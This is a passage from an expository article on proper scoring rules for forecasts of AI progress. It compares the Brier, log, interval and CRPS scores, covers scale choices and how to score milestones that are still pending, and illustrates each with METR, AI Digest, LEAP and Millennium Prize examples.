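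Murphy diagrams are already used in measuring AI capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on how often 26 AI systems succeed at 228 software tasks. METR summarizes each system by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian compared statistical models of these success rates using 12 metrics: the log score, the Brier score, and threshold scores around 50% and 80%, each with three ways of weighting the tasks. A variant of METR's method beat the original on every metric except the 50% threshold score with equally weighted tasks, which depends only on the 50% time horizons. Their own two models had better point estimates than that variant on all 12 metrics, and the Murphy diagram showed them ahead of it at almost every threshold above 40%.

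They also averaged each threshold score over a window 10 points wide, because the score at a single threshold is noisy. The noise would be worse for a panel with a few dozen resolved milestones, whose Murphy diagrams will often cross by chance.

### Rare milestones with high stakes

For some milestones, the decision threshold is far below 50%. If safeguards against a dangerous AI capability cost a hundredth of the harm they would prevent, a regulator should put them in place once the chance of that capability is above 1%. Whether a forecaster says 1% or 0.01% then matters a great deal.

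Suppose a milestone's true chance of happening is 1%. An honest forecaster expects a Brier penalty of 0.0099, and someone who says 0.01% expects about 0.0100, only 1% more. Under the log score, the honest forecaster expects 0.056 and the one who says 0.01% expects 0.092, about 65% more. When all the forecasts in a set are below 1%, the average Brier score is almost exactly the share of milestones that happened, so using it to compare forecasters on rare catastrophes would give near ties.

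The log score is much better at this, but its weights aren't neutral either. It gives about as much total weight to thresholds between 0.01% and 0.1% as to those between 1% and 10%. A decision-maker who would never act on a 0.1% chance has no reason to care about the difference between 0.01% and 0.1%.

A grader can also build a rule from the thresholds that matter. Suppose a regulator's threshold is somewhere between 1% and 10%, and the grader spreads the weight evenly over that range. For the Olympiad, the superforecasters would get 85% of the worst possible penalty and the experts 15%, compared with 95% and 84% under the ordinary Brier score. The new rule gives forecasts of 20% and 90% the same score, but mixing in a little of the Brier score fixes this and makes the whole rule strictly proper.

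Agreeing on the range is hard because people who disagree about how dangerous a capability is, or how costly the safeguards are, will want different thresholds. Someone who picks the thresholds after seeing the forecasts can influence who wins, so organizers should publish the weights before they collect any forecasts.

While none of the rare events has happened, no choice of weights can penalize forecasts for being too low. If 50 independent milestones each have a 1% chance, there is a 61% chance that none of them happens. In that case, under every proper rule, a forecaster who said 0.01% every time scores at least as well as one who correctly said 1%.

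### Training forecasters on different rules

In theory, a forecaster who wants a low score should give the same honest probability under any strictly proper rule. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for language models that learn from their scores in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, changing only the scoring rule.

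The 8,041 yes-or-no questions were based on news events between July 2024 and January 2026 and had horizons of 7 to 90 days. One example is whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff in February 2026. The model saw only news from before a cutoff date. It answered each question eight times, and training increased the probability of the answers that scored better than the average of the eight. The researchers kept 965 questions for the final test, of which 28.5% resolved "yes".

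Besides the Brier and log scores, they used the spherical score and two rules that weight thresholds according to a beta distribution. The spherical score divides the probability given to the outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). Of the two beta rules, Beta(2,8) emphasizes low thresholds, with a peak at 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) concentrates on thresholds near 50%.

In the table, calibration error is the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies after sorting the forecasts into ten bins. Discrimination is the chance that a forecast for an event that happened was higher than one for an event that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Higher is better for discrimination, and lower is better in the other columns.

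| Trained on | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

For comparison, someone who said 28.5% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.204 and a log score of 0.598.

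All five rules improved the model. Beta(8,8) helped least and left the calibration error almost as high as before training. This makes sense if the model mostly needed to learn how low a probability to give unlikely events, since Beta(8,8) puts almost no weight on low probabilities. The other four rules gave similar results. The copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score (0.1648, against 0.1653 for the copy trained on the log score), and the copy trained on the log score had the best log score, but this pattern may not hold up.

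The ranking didn't hold up when Turtel and colleagues repeated the training for the log and Brier scores with three random seeds each. On average, the log-trained models did better on both the Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662) and the log score (0.513 against 0.524). Discrimination was identical. The log-trained models also had a lower average calibration error, although one of the three was about as poorly calibrated as the Brier-trained models. The ranking changed again when the graders used one answer per question instead of pooling five, and Beta(2,8) then had the best Brier score, log score and calibration.

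A difference in the kinds of errors was more robust, and it held across the three seeds. According to a statistical model that separates systematic bias, useful information and random noise, Brier training gave forecasts that contained more information about the outcomes, while log training gave less bias and less noise. This matters in practice because averaging several answers cancels noise, which the Brier-trained copy had more of. Taking the median of five answers improved the Brier-trained copy's score from 0.165 to 0.161, and the log-trained copy's from 0.165 to 0.163.

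For long-horizon AI forecasts, this is evidence that the scoring rule can affect how a forecaster learns, even when it shouldn't affect what a perfect forecaster says. But the evidence comes from one model, one set of questions and horizons of at most three months. The copies also used different amounts of computing power, since the average answer was about seven times as long under Beta(8,8) as under the spherical score. The researchers limited forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the experiment doesn't cover the extreme probabilities where the Brier and log scores disagree most. Human forecasters on AI milestones get far fewer graded questions to learn from, and Turtel and colleagues suspect that people may respond less to the choice of rule.

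### The arguments for each rule

People who prefer the Brier score like that it is bounded. No single question can add more than 1 to the total, so a ranking can't depend entirely on one surprise, and nobody has to choose a cap. The bound also limits the effect of grading mistakes. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 0.1% chance, and the question, one of 100, is wrongly resolved "yes". The error adds 0.01 to their average Brier score and 0.069 to their average log score. The log score increase is larger than the difference between the best and worst rules in the training experiment. Such errors are a realistic possibility because the outcomes of AI milestone questions are often disputed.

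Another argument for the Brier score is symmetry. The expected cost of saying 2.3% when the truth is 8.6% is 0.004, the same as the cost of saying 8.6% when the truth is 2.3%. Under the log score, those costs are 0.052 and 0.035. The economist Reinhard Selten argued in 1998 that a scoring rule should treat the two errors alike and proved that only the quadratic rule, of which the Brier score is a version, does so. Savage had proved this for yes-or-no events in 1971. Whether symmetry is desirable depends on the milestone. For a dangerous capability, understating the chance is usually the worse error, and the log score's asymmetry goes in the right direction. (For a dangerous capability with a chance above 50%, it goes in the wrong direction.)

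Defenders of the log score emphasize that the difference between two forecasters' total log penalties shows how much the outcomes should shift your trust from one to the other. The Olympiad gap of 1.32 corresponds to a ratio of 3.7, which is the experts' 8.6% divided by the superforecasters' 2.3%. On this evidence alone, someone who had considered the two groups equally credible should now give the experts 79% of their trust and the superforecasters 21%. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) notes that, of these three rules, only the log score is consistent with this kind of updating.

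The log score also measures information. With base-2 logarithms, it measures surprise in bits, so the Olympiad result carried 5.4 bits of surprise for the superforecasters and 3.5 for the experts. The expected penalty for misreporting is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another.

When a question has more than two possible outcomes, the log score depends only on the probability given to the one that happened. The Brier score also depends on how the forecaster divided the rest. Suppose a question asks whether a milestone will arrive before 2030, between 2030 and 2040, or later, and it arrives in 2035. A forecast of 60%, 40% and 0% for the three periods gets a worse Brier score than a forecast of 31%, 38% and 31%, even though the first gave the correct period a higher probability. Bickel points out that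 students would see this as unfair in an exam. A supporter of the Brier score could reply that putting 60% on the wrong period was an error and deserves a penalty.

Bickel also checked how often the choice of rule matters. Students in a Stanford decision analysis course assigned probabilities to four possible answers on each of 15 exam questions. Over five years and 1,030 students, the rankings by total score under the log and quadratic rules had a correlation of 0.991. On individual questions, the correlation was as low as 0.906. In an older experiment with 72 people forecasting stock prices, it ranged from 0.768 to 0.938 across ten sessions. With many questions, the choice of rule will probably change few positions in a ranking. It matters more for a dozen milestones with one big surprise, which is more typical of AI forecasting.

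## Scoring ranges, percentiles and whole distributions

A yes-or-no question about a benchmark needs a threshold, such as "above 80%", and the answer gives little information about what the forecaster expects far from that threshold. A range, a few percentiles or a full probability distribution shows more of what the forecaster expects, but needs different scoring rules.

In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast how AI would progress during 2025. For seven quantities, most of them benchmark scores, people could add an 80% range to their median, meaning a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. According to Epoch AI's counts, 702 of the 906 ranges across the seven questions, or 77%, contained the outcome.

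Statisticians call this share coverage. Overall coverage of 77% is close to the 80% expected of a well-calibrated group, but coverage was 87% for one coding benchmark and only 58% for AI companies' revenue. The 906 ranges also concern just seven outcomes, so one surprise can make dozens of ranges miss.

The bigger problem is that coverage doesn't account for the width of the ranges. A forecaster who always gives a range of 0% to 100% has 100% coverage, because that range contains every possible benchmark score. A forecaster who wants exactly 80% coverage can give that range on four questions out of five and a range that is sure to miss on the fifth.

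Preferring the narrowest ranges among forecasters with the right coverage doesn't solve this. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a process that is sometimes easy to predict and sometimes hard, and made 100,000 forecasts with each of three methods for 95% ranges:

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range that follows the current state of the process | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
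| Same range every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Range designed for the smallest average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The method with the smallest average width shrinks its range to a single point when the process is hardest to predict, and makes up the lost coverage at easier times. It would rank first on coverage and width together, but the interval score in the last column ranks it behind the method that follows the process.

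### The interval score

Suppose a forecaster gives a range from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, with equal chances of a miss on either side. The interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the nearer end, if it falls outside)

For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so the penalty is 10 for each point by which the outcome falls outside the range. The penalty per point is 4 for a 50% range and 20 for a 90% range.

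SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, is a good example. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. Three forecasters who gave 80% ranges would have scored as follows:

| 80% range | Width | Miss | Interval score | Multiplied by α/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to 90 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 85 to 92 | 7 | 4.1 | 48 | 4.8 |
| 40 to 100 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 6.0 |

The range of 40 to 100 contains the outcome but still gets the worst score. This seems fair because more than half of the range was impossible. OpenAI's o3 model had reached 71.7% by the start of 2025, and a best-ever score can't fall. Narrowing the range to 71.7 to 100 would have lowered the penalty to 28.3.

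The factor 2/α makes the rule proper. Suppose a forecaster with an 80% range considers raising the upper end by one point. This always adds 1 to the penalty for width, but it cuts the penalty for a miss by 10 if the outcome is above the new end. Raising the end therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of a higher outcome is above 10%, so the best upper end is the forecaster's true 90th percentile. By the same reasoning, the best lower end is the 10th percentile.

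The interval score also sensibly gives near misses a small penalty. If the FrontierMath outcome had been 41.9%, 0.6 points above the LEAP panel's middle range of 23.3% to 41.3%, the panel's interval score would have risen from 18 to 20.4.

Some papers multiply the whole score by α/2. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) do this in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, so each point of a miss adds 1 to the score and each point of width adds α/2. For 80% ranges, this makes the score 10 times smaller, so comparisons across papers can be off by that factor. A single evaluation can also use both versions. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026), a study of epidemic forecasts, defines the unscaled score for 80% ranges and then uses α/2 as the weights when it combines ranges at 11 levels.

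The factor doesn't affect a ranking if everyone gives ranges of the same level, but it does when a grader adds up scores from several levels. Without it, the penalty for missing a 90% range by one point is five times the penalty for missing a 50% range by one point, and the factor makes the two equal.

### From one percentile to the whole curve

The interval score is the sum of two simpler penalties, one for each end of the range. Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, scores a single percentile. If a forecaster reports x as the value that the outcome has a probability τ of falling below, and the outcome is y, the loss is

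τ(y − x) if the outcome is above x, and (1 − τ)(x − y) if it is below

For the 85 to 92 range, the outcome was 4.1 points below the 10th percentile, which gives a loss of 0.9 × 4.1 = 3.69. It was 11.1 points below the 90th percentile, which gives a loss of only 0.1 × 11.1 = 1.11, because outcomes should usually fall below a 90th percentile. The two losses sum to 4.8, which equals the interval score multiplied by α/2. For a median, the loss is half the absolute error.

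Quantile loss suits surveys like LEAP, which ask for percentiles. The panel's 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts for FrontierMath were 23.3%, 31% and 41.3%, so the outcome of 40.7% gives losses of 4.35, 4.85 and 0.15. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the two lower percentiles, because the panel's median was too low while its 75th percentile was about right.

If a grader takes the quantile loss at every percentile, averages the results and doubles the average, the answer is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Another route to the same number starts from the Brier score. For every possible threshold z, the forecast gives a probability F(z) that the outcome will be at or below z. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all of these yes-or-no questions:

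CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome was at or below z and 0 otherwise. The result is in the same units as the outcome. If someone forecasts a single number with no uncertainty, it equals the absolute error, so a grader can compare a person who gave a curve with a person who gave one number.

Gneiting and Raftery give a third form of the score, which is easy to interpret. It is the average distance between the outcome and values drawn at random from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws. Spreading out a forecast raises both terms, and forecasters score best on average when they report the spread they actually believe.

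A grader with only a few percentiles can approximate the CRPS. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) describes the weighted interval score, which combines the error of the median with the interval scores of several ranges. Weighting each range's score by α/2 makes the combined score approach the CRPS as the number of ranges grows. The LEAP panel's three FrontierMath percentiles have a weighted interval score of 6.2 points. The median alone, treated as a certain forecast, would have scored 9.7.

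Because the CRPS is a sum over thresholds, a grader can also plot the Brier score at each threshold before adding them up. Taggart and colleagues did so for simulated forecasts of when a product would fail. One forecaster had more information than another but expected failures too late. The better-informed forecaster did better on questions about failure within 6.5 months or less, and worse on questions beyond 7 months. The total CRPS was nearly the same (1.00 against 0.95). A plot like this for AGI dates could show that one group is more reliable about 2030 and another about 2050, once enough such events had happened. (Taggart and colleagues also adapt these scores to events that are still pending.)

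### Credit for being close

The log score also works for whole distributions, with the probability density at the outcome in place of the probability. It depends only on that density, while the CRPS depends on the whole distribution.

The two rules can disagree about the SWE-bench forecasts. Suppose each forecaster's distribution is a bell curve whose 10th and 90th percentiles are the ends of their range. (The widest curve runs past 100%, which a careful forecaster would have cut off.)

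| 80% range | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 70 to 90 | 1.9 | 2.98 |
| 85 to 92 | 6.1 | 5.80 |
| 40 to 100 | 7.5 | 4.18 |

The CRPS scores the forecast of 85 to 92 better than the forecast of 40 to 100 because most of the narrow forecast's probability lies within ten points of the outcome, 80.9. The log score ranks the wide forecast higher because it gave the outcome a higher probability density, about 1.5% per point against 0.3% for the narrow forecast.

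Bracher and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement with two forecasts for a count that turned out to be 190. One had a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the other had a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The log score slightly favored the lower, wider forecast (9.37 against 9.69), while the weighted interval score clearly favored the higher one (88.9 against 105.3, as given in *Correction* by Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022). If the count were hospital beds, planning for the 95th percentile would have meant 128 beds with the higher forecast and 118 with the lower one, so the higher forecast would have been better, though still far short of the 190 needed.

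The right score depends on what the forecast is for. Gneiting and Raftery quote the statistician José Bernardo's view that only the probability near the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions, and note that atmospheric scientists have argued otherwise. Someone comparing two theories of AI progress has good reason to use the log score. A company or ministry preparing for a certain level of capability is better served by a forecast that is close than by one that is far off, so the CRPS seems the better default there.

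A rule that scores the probability a forecaster put within some distance of the outcome, say five points, isn't proper. Bracher and colleagues report that an influenza forecasting challenge used a rule of this type until its 2018/2019 season. Gneiting and Raftery tested one on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure whose stated uncertainty was too small (errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread suggested). They looked for the factor by which to multiply the spread to get the best score. That factor was 1.62 under the CRPS and 2.41 under the log score. When they scored the probability within one millibar of the outcome, it was 0.02, which would have made these overconfident forecasts almost certain.

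The best log score required more widening than the best CRPS because the log score heavily penalized a few forecasts with almost no spread. This sensitivity is useful if those forecasts reflect real overconfidence, but a defect if they were technical accidents.

### Drawing a curve through a few percentiles

Bracher and colleagues point out that a log score can't be computed from percentiles alone. Someone has to choose a curve that passes through them, and the score depends on that choice. Suppose a forecaster gives 70, 80 and 90 as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the scores of three curves that pass through these points, first for the actual outcome and then for a hypothetical outcome of 60.

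| Curve | Log score, outcome 80.9 | Log score, outcome 60 | CRPS, outcome 80.9 | CRPS, outcome 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 2.98 | 6.26 | 1.9 | 15.6 |
| Probability spread evenly between percentiles, ending at 65 and 95 | 3.22 | infinite | 2.1 | 15.6 |
| Probability spread evenly between percentiles, ending at 0 and 100 | 3.22 | 6.55 | 2.4 | 14.5 |

The forecaster never said whether 60 was possible, so the infinite penalty would come entirely from the grader's choice of curve. The CRPS also depends on that choice, but much less. Quantile loss needs no curve, so it is the natural choice for LEAP and other surveys that collect three to five percentiles.

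Forecasters who report a density can also game the log score when outcomes are rounded. Companies report SWE-bench scores to one decimal place, for example, so a forecaster could put a thin, tall spike on each of the 1,001 possible values and improve their log score without limit by making the spikes thinner. According to Gneiting and Raftery, this problem came up in a forecasting challenge in 2005. The grader can avoid it by using the CRPS, or by applying the log score to the probability the forecast gives each rounded value.

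### Billions or doublings

All of these penalties except the log score depend on the units. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The error was $14.4 billion, or 0.93 doublings. A forecast that was too high by the same factor would have been $57.8 billion, an error of $27.4 billion but still 0.93 doublings.

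When a quantity grows exponentially, scoring forecasts in raw units penalizes guessing too low less than guessing too high. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) worked this out for epidemics in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*. If a forecast gets the average growth rate wrong by ε over a period t, the penalty for underestimating is only e^(−εt) times the penalty for overestimating. The imbalance grows with the horizon, so it matters more for a 2040 forecast than for one about next year.

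The choice of units can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one person had given an 80% range of $10 billion to $25 billion for the revenue question and another had given $20 billion to $100 billion:

| 80% range | Interval score in billions of dollars | Interval score in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion to $25 billion | 69 | 4.1 |
| $20 billion to $100 billion | 80 | 2.3 |

If forecasters predict the length of software task that an AI model can complete, and the outcome is 16 hours, forecasts of 8 and 32 hours are both one doubling off. Measured in hours, though, the error of the higher forecast is twice as large.

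Errors measured in doublings convert easily into time. If task length doubles every six months, a forecast that is off by one doubling is six months early or late. Bosse and colleagues show that the absolute error in logarithms equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast. The same error in growth rate therefore gets ten times the penalty over ten years that it gets over one. Dividing by the horizon corrects for this, which is allowed because the horizon is known in advance.

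Errors measured in doublings can also be split into parts that add up to the total. The survey gave forecasters a starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion, which partly relied on numbers from August 2024. Epoch AI's better estimate for the end of 2024 was $6.4 billion. If forecasters extrapolated from the figure they saw, the outdated start explains 0.45 of the 0.93 doublings, and faster growth than they expected explains the other 0.48. Epoch AI estimates that revenue grew about 4.8-fold in the year, while many respondents were extrapolating two- to threefold growth.

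Bosse and colleagues explain that a grader can change the scale without losing propriety by applying the same transformation to the forecast and the outcome before scoring, as long as the transformation doesn't depend on the forecast or on anything still unknown when people make their forecasts. For the CRPS, the transformation should also be strictly increasing, such as a logarithm or a square root. Percentiles carry over directly, since the 90th percentile of log revenue is the logarithm of the 90th percentile of revenue. A forecaster who reported a mean would have to give a new one, because means don't carry over this way.

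Some similar-looking procedures break propriety:

- Taking the logarithm of the score, instead of the logarithm of the forecast and outcome, favors overconfident forecasts.
- Dividing the error by the outcome, as in a percentage error, can make it pay to report something other than one's true belief. Dividing by last year's value is fine.

Neither points nor doublings are ideal for benchmark scores, because scores can't go above 100%. Going from 98% to 99% halves the failures, while going from 50% to 51% cuts them by only 2%. Log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], are a legitimate alternative because they increase with the score. On SWE-bench Verified, where the actual score was 80.9%, a forecast of 90% was closer than 70% in points (9.1 against 10.9) but further away in log-odds (0.75 against 0.60).

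The choice of scale also matters for dates. A five-year error is proportionally larger for a milestone three years away than for one thirty years away. Scoring the logarithm of the waiting time penalizes a forecast of three years when the outcome is six the same as a forecast of fifteen when the outcome is thirty.

Bosse and colleagues rescored COVID-19 forecasts by seven models for 32 European locations, from March 2021 to December 2022, using logarithms of the counts instead of raw counts. The ranking of the models barely changed for a single forecast, but it changed considerably for averages over many forecasts, and more at longer horizons. Large countries and epidemic peaks dominated the raw-count scores, which penalized models most for missing a downturn. Scoring the logarithms penalized them more for missing an upswing that began from low numbers. The combined forecast of all the models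 came first either way.

A similar effect would occur in AI surveys that average CRPS over questions, because a CRPS in billions of dollars and a CRPS in benchmark points are in different units. The log score avoids part of this problem, because changing the scale adds the same amount to everyone's log score on a question and so leaves the differences between forecasters the same.

There is probably no neutral scale for measuring forecast error. A power company that has to supply data centers loses money because of the error in gigawatts, while someone testing a model of AI progress learns more from the error in growth rate. Organizers should announce the scale with the question, and could reasonably publish scores on both.

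### When more capable models forecast worse

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that the choice of scoring rule can reverse the trend between models' capability and their forecasting performance. They ranked 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale, and measured how closely those ranks matched the models' ranks as forecasters. A correlation of +1 means that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 means that they always forecast worse.

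The main test used the strategy game Freeciv. AI players competed against each other, and the researchers froze each game at some turn, described its state in words and asked the models about its future. Some questions were yes-or-no, such as whether the Romans' treasury would exceed its earlier level. For others, the models forecast the future value itself as five percentiles from the 10th to the 90th. The researchers scored the yes-or-no answers with the Brier score and the percentiles with the CRPS.

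More capable models did better on the CRPS at the shortest horizon, with a correlation of +0.67, but worse at the longest, with a correlation of −0.42. On the yes-or-no questions, the correlation was +0.45.

Those were different questions, so Merrill and colleagues also turned the percentile forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts. For each quantity, they used the median outcome across 55 game worlds as a threshold and calculated the probability each forecast gave of the outcome exceeding it. They did something similar with weekly measles cases in US states between 1928 and 1962.

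| Test | Correlation under the Brier score | Correlation under the CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Game quantities that often collapse, same forecasts | +0.50 | −0.51 |
| Measles cases 16 weeks ahead, same forecasts | +0.28 to +0.55, depending on the threshold | −0.40 |

In the measles result, the more capable models had worse CRPS even though they had better Brier scores at all nine thresholds the researchers tried. This is possible because the CRPS adds up Brier scores over every threshold, including those above the highest one tested, which 90% of outcomes stayed below. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance to a million cases or more, and 500 occur. The Brier penalty at each threshold in between may be as low as 0.01, but the penalties add up to at least about 10,000 cases.

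Overshoots of this kind seem to cause the result. When Merrill and colleagues split the CRPS into percentiles, they found the reversal in the 90th percentile and almost no change in the 10th. On the measles data, several models had average penalties above 100,000 cases, while some of the best had averages around 400. Yet the typical forecast was too low. On average, only 21% of outcomes fell below a model's 90th percentile, when 90% should have. More capable models came closer to 90%, so they did better on coverage, as they did on the Brier score.

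Merrill and colleagues trace the overshoots to accelerating growth that suddenly stops. The correlation was −0.62 for simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a government intervened. There was no reversal for influenza or for series that grew linearly and then dropped. More capable models were better at spotting exponential growth and extended it further. In a forecast of Brazilian hyperinflation, Claude Opus 4.6's output mentioned that a currency reform might stabilize prices, but its median forecast still followed the trend and was about seven million times too high.

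The sign change is good evidence that a single threshold can hide very large errors, but weaker evidence about who forecasts better in general. The housing, COVID-19 and hyperinflation series also showed the reversal, but in all of them growth was already known to have stopped. The measles data were not selected this way, but the confidence interval for the correlation at the longest horizon, 20 weeks, runs from −0.69 to −0.03. Telling the models in one sentence that the numbers described a communicable disease moved that correlation from −0.50 to −0.08 among the 23 models that answered reliably.

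Using a logarithmic scale could also shrink the reversal or remove it. Measured in doublings, the penalty for the forecast with a 10% chance of a million cases would be about 0.1 instead of 10,000 cases. Merrill and colleagues argue that a tail-sensitive score should capture the size of the overshoot. That is convincing for hospital beds, but less so for AI capability, where people often care about the growth rate.

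The study also contains no forecasts of AI progress. Many measures of AI progress do grow exponentially, so forecasters risk overshooting if a trend breaks, but a forecaster with a high upper tail does well if the trend continues. People underestimated 2025 revenue growth.

### What a table of medians leaves out

AI Digest recruited its 421 forecasters mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the results are weak evidence of what the wider public or AI researchers as a whole would have forecast.

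The five benchmark questions had these results:

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55%, then 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
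| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The medians look good, apart from the 20-point miss on Cybench. Epoch AI thinks many people ignored the existing trend there, or expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability. The SWE-bench median is less impressive than it looks, because it missed by 7.1 points and a forecast of no change from o3's 71.7% would have missed by 9.2.

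A median can be a poor guide to the forecasts behind it. On FrontierMath, the median was almost exactly right, but nearly a quarter of the ranges missed. On SWE-bench, the median was ten times further off, but only 13% of the ranges missed.

Part of the explanation for FrontierMath is that the survey was open when OpenAI announced o3, whose score was far above the previous record. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high after it. The 40% figure combines these two groups, which were wrong in opposite directions. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast is the median of everyone's medians, so it needn't match the view of any group of respondents.

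AI Digest scored people individually and published a leaderboard, on which higher scores are better. Eli Lifland, who chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved, left himself off the leaderboard. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected it sooner (an average of 0.059 against −0.014), but the difference could easily be due to chance, since scores ranged from about −6 to 2. This comparison requires individual forecasts, which the medians don't provide.

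The ranges could show more, such as whether people who missed the revenue outcome missed by a little or a lot, but only if someone publishes the ranges' widths and applies the interval score. Even then, the scores would cover only a minority of respondents, because ranges were optional. On RE-Bench, 149 of the 380 people who answered gave a valid one.

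## Scoring milestones that have not happened yet

All the scores so far need an outcome. A question about whether a milestone will arrive by 2040 resolves as soon as the milestone arrives, but otherwise stays open until the end of 2040. Every such question that has an outcome in 2030 will therefore have resolved "yes".

Scoring only the milestones that have already happened favors people who expected early dates. Suppose Fay gives each of ten milestones an 80% chance of happening by 2040, and Gus gives each 30%. By 2030, two have happened. On those two, Fay's average Brier score is 0.04 and Gus's is 0.49. If one more happens by 2040 and the other seven don't, the final averages are 0.46 for Fay and 0.21 for Gus.

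Scoring only the resolved questions also makes a proper rule improper. Suppose a forecaster thinks the milestone has probability q of happening before the grading date, and reports probability p that it will happen by 2040. The question is scored only if the milestone has happened, so their expected Brier penalty is q(1 − p)². For any q above zero, they minimize this penalty by reporting 100%.

Statisticians call a milestone's date right-censored when the milestone has not happened by the time of grading. A grader in 2030 knows only that the date of a pending milestone is later than 2030, and a good score should use that information.

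### The Millennium Prize question

LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems is an example of a milestone that could stay pending for a long time. The median expert gave a probability of 20.4% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 20.5%.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the solution gives cases in which the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid motion "blow up". On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of these problems. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language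 that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers.

The criteria that Murphy and colleagues wrote are too strict for the question to be marked "yes" now. They require credible reports by the Clay Mathematics Institute that a solution was found by AI, or by humans who testify to substantial AI assistance. For the assistance to count as substantial, most of a panel of five specialists must agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Without such reports from the institute, the question resolves "no".

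The panel of specialists would probably agree, since the mathematicians who coordinated OpenAI's roughly 10,000 agents did not contribute as subject experts, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). The condition requiring reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute is harder to meet. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, the institute called the Riemann announcement a moment of enormous historic significance. But it said the road to "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous and defended the "unhurried" pace of its evaluations. By then there was no public sign that anyone had resolved the LEAP question for any of its three dates.

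The criteria don't mention the prize, so a statement from the Clay Mathematics Institute that a solution exists might be enough. In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview, though, Mayland assumes that Clay's prize rules apply. These require publication in a qualifying outlet, a two-year wait, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Alpöge released code instead of a traditional paper, so the two years may not have started. Clay has awarded the prize for only one Millennium problem, the Poincaré conjecture, and its decision came seven years after publication. The same delay after the November 2026 proof would put the decision in 2033, so the 2030 question would resolve "no" and the 2040 question "yes".

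### Five forecasters and 10,000 products

Taggart and colleagues, who work at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, tested ways of scoring pending events in a simulation where they knew in advance who should win. They simulated how long 10,000 products would last before failing. Each product's lifetime was the sum of three random waits, which averaged three months, two months and one month. Five forecasters gave a probability distribution for each lifetime:

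- Lucy knows only how lifetimes vary overall.
- Muli also knows how long the first wait was.
- Hannah knows the first two waits.
- Penny knows what Hannah knows, but expects the last wait to be half as long as it really is on average.
- Omar also knows what Hannah knows, but expects the last wait to be three times as long.

Hannah should score best because she has the most information and uses it correctly. Muli should beat Lucy for the same reason. The table shows their average scores under the ordinary CRPS and two methods that graders might use before all the products have failed.

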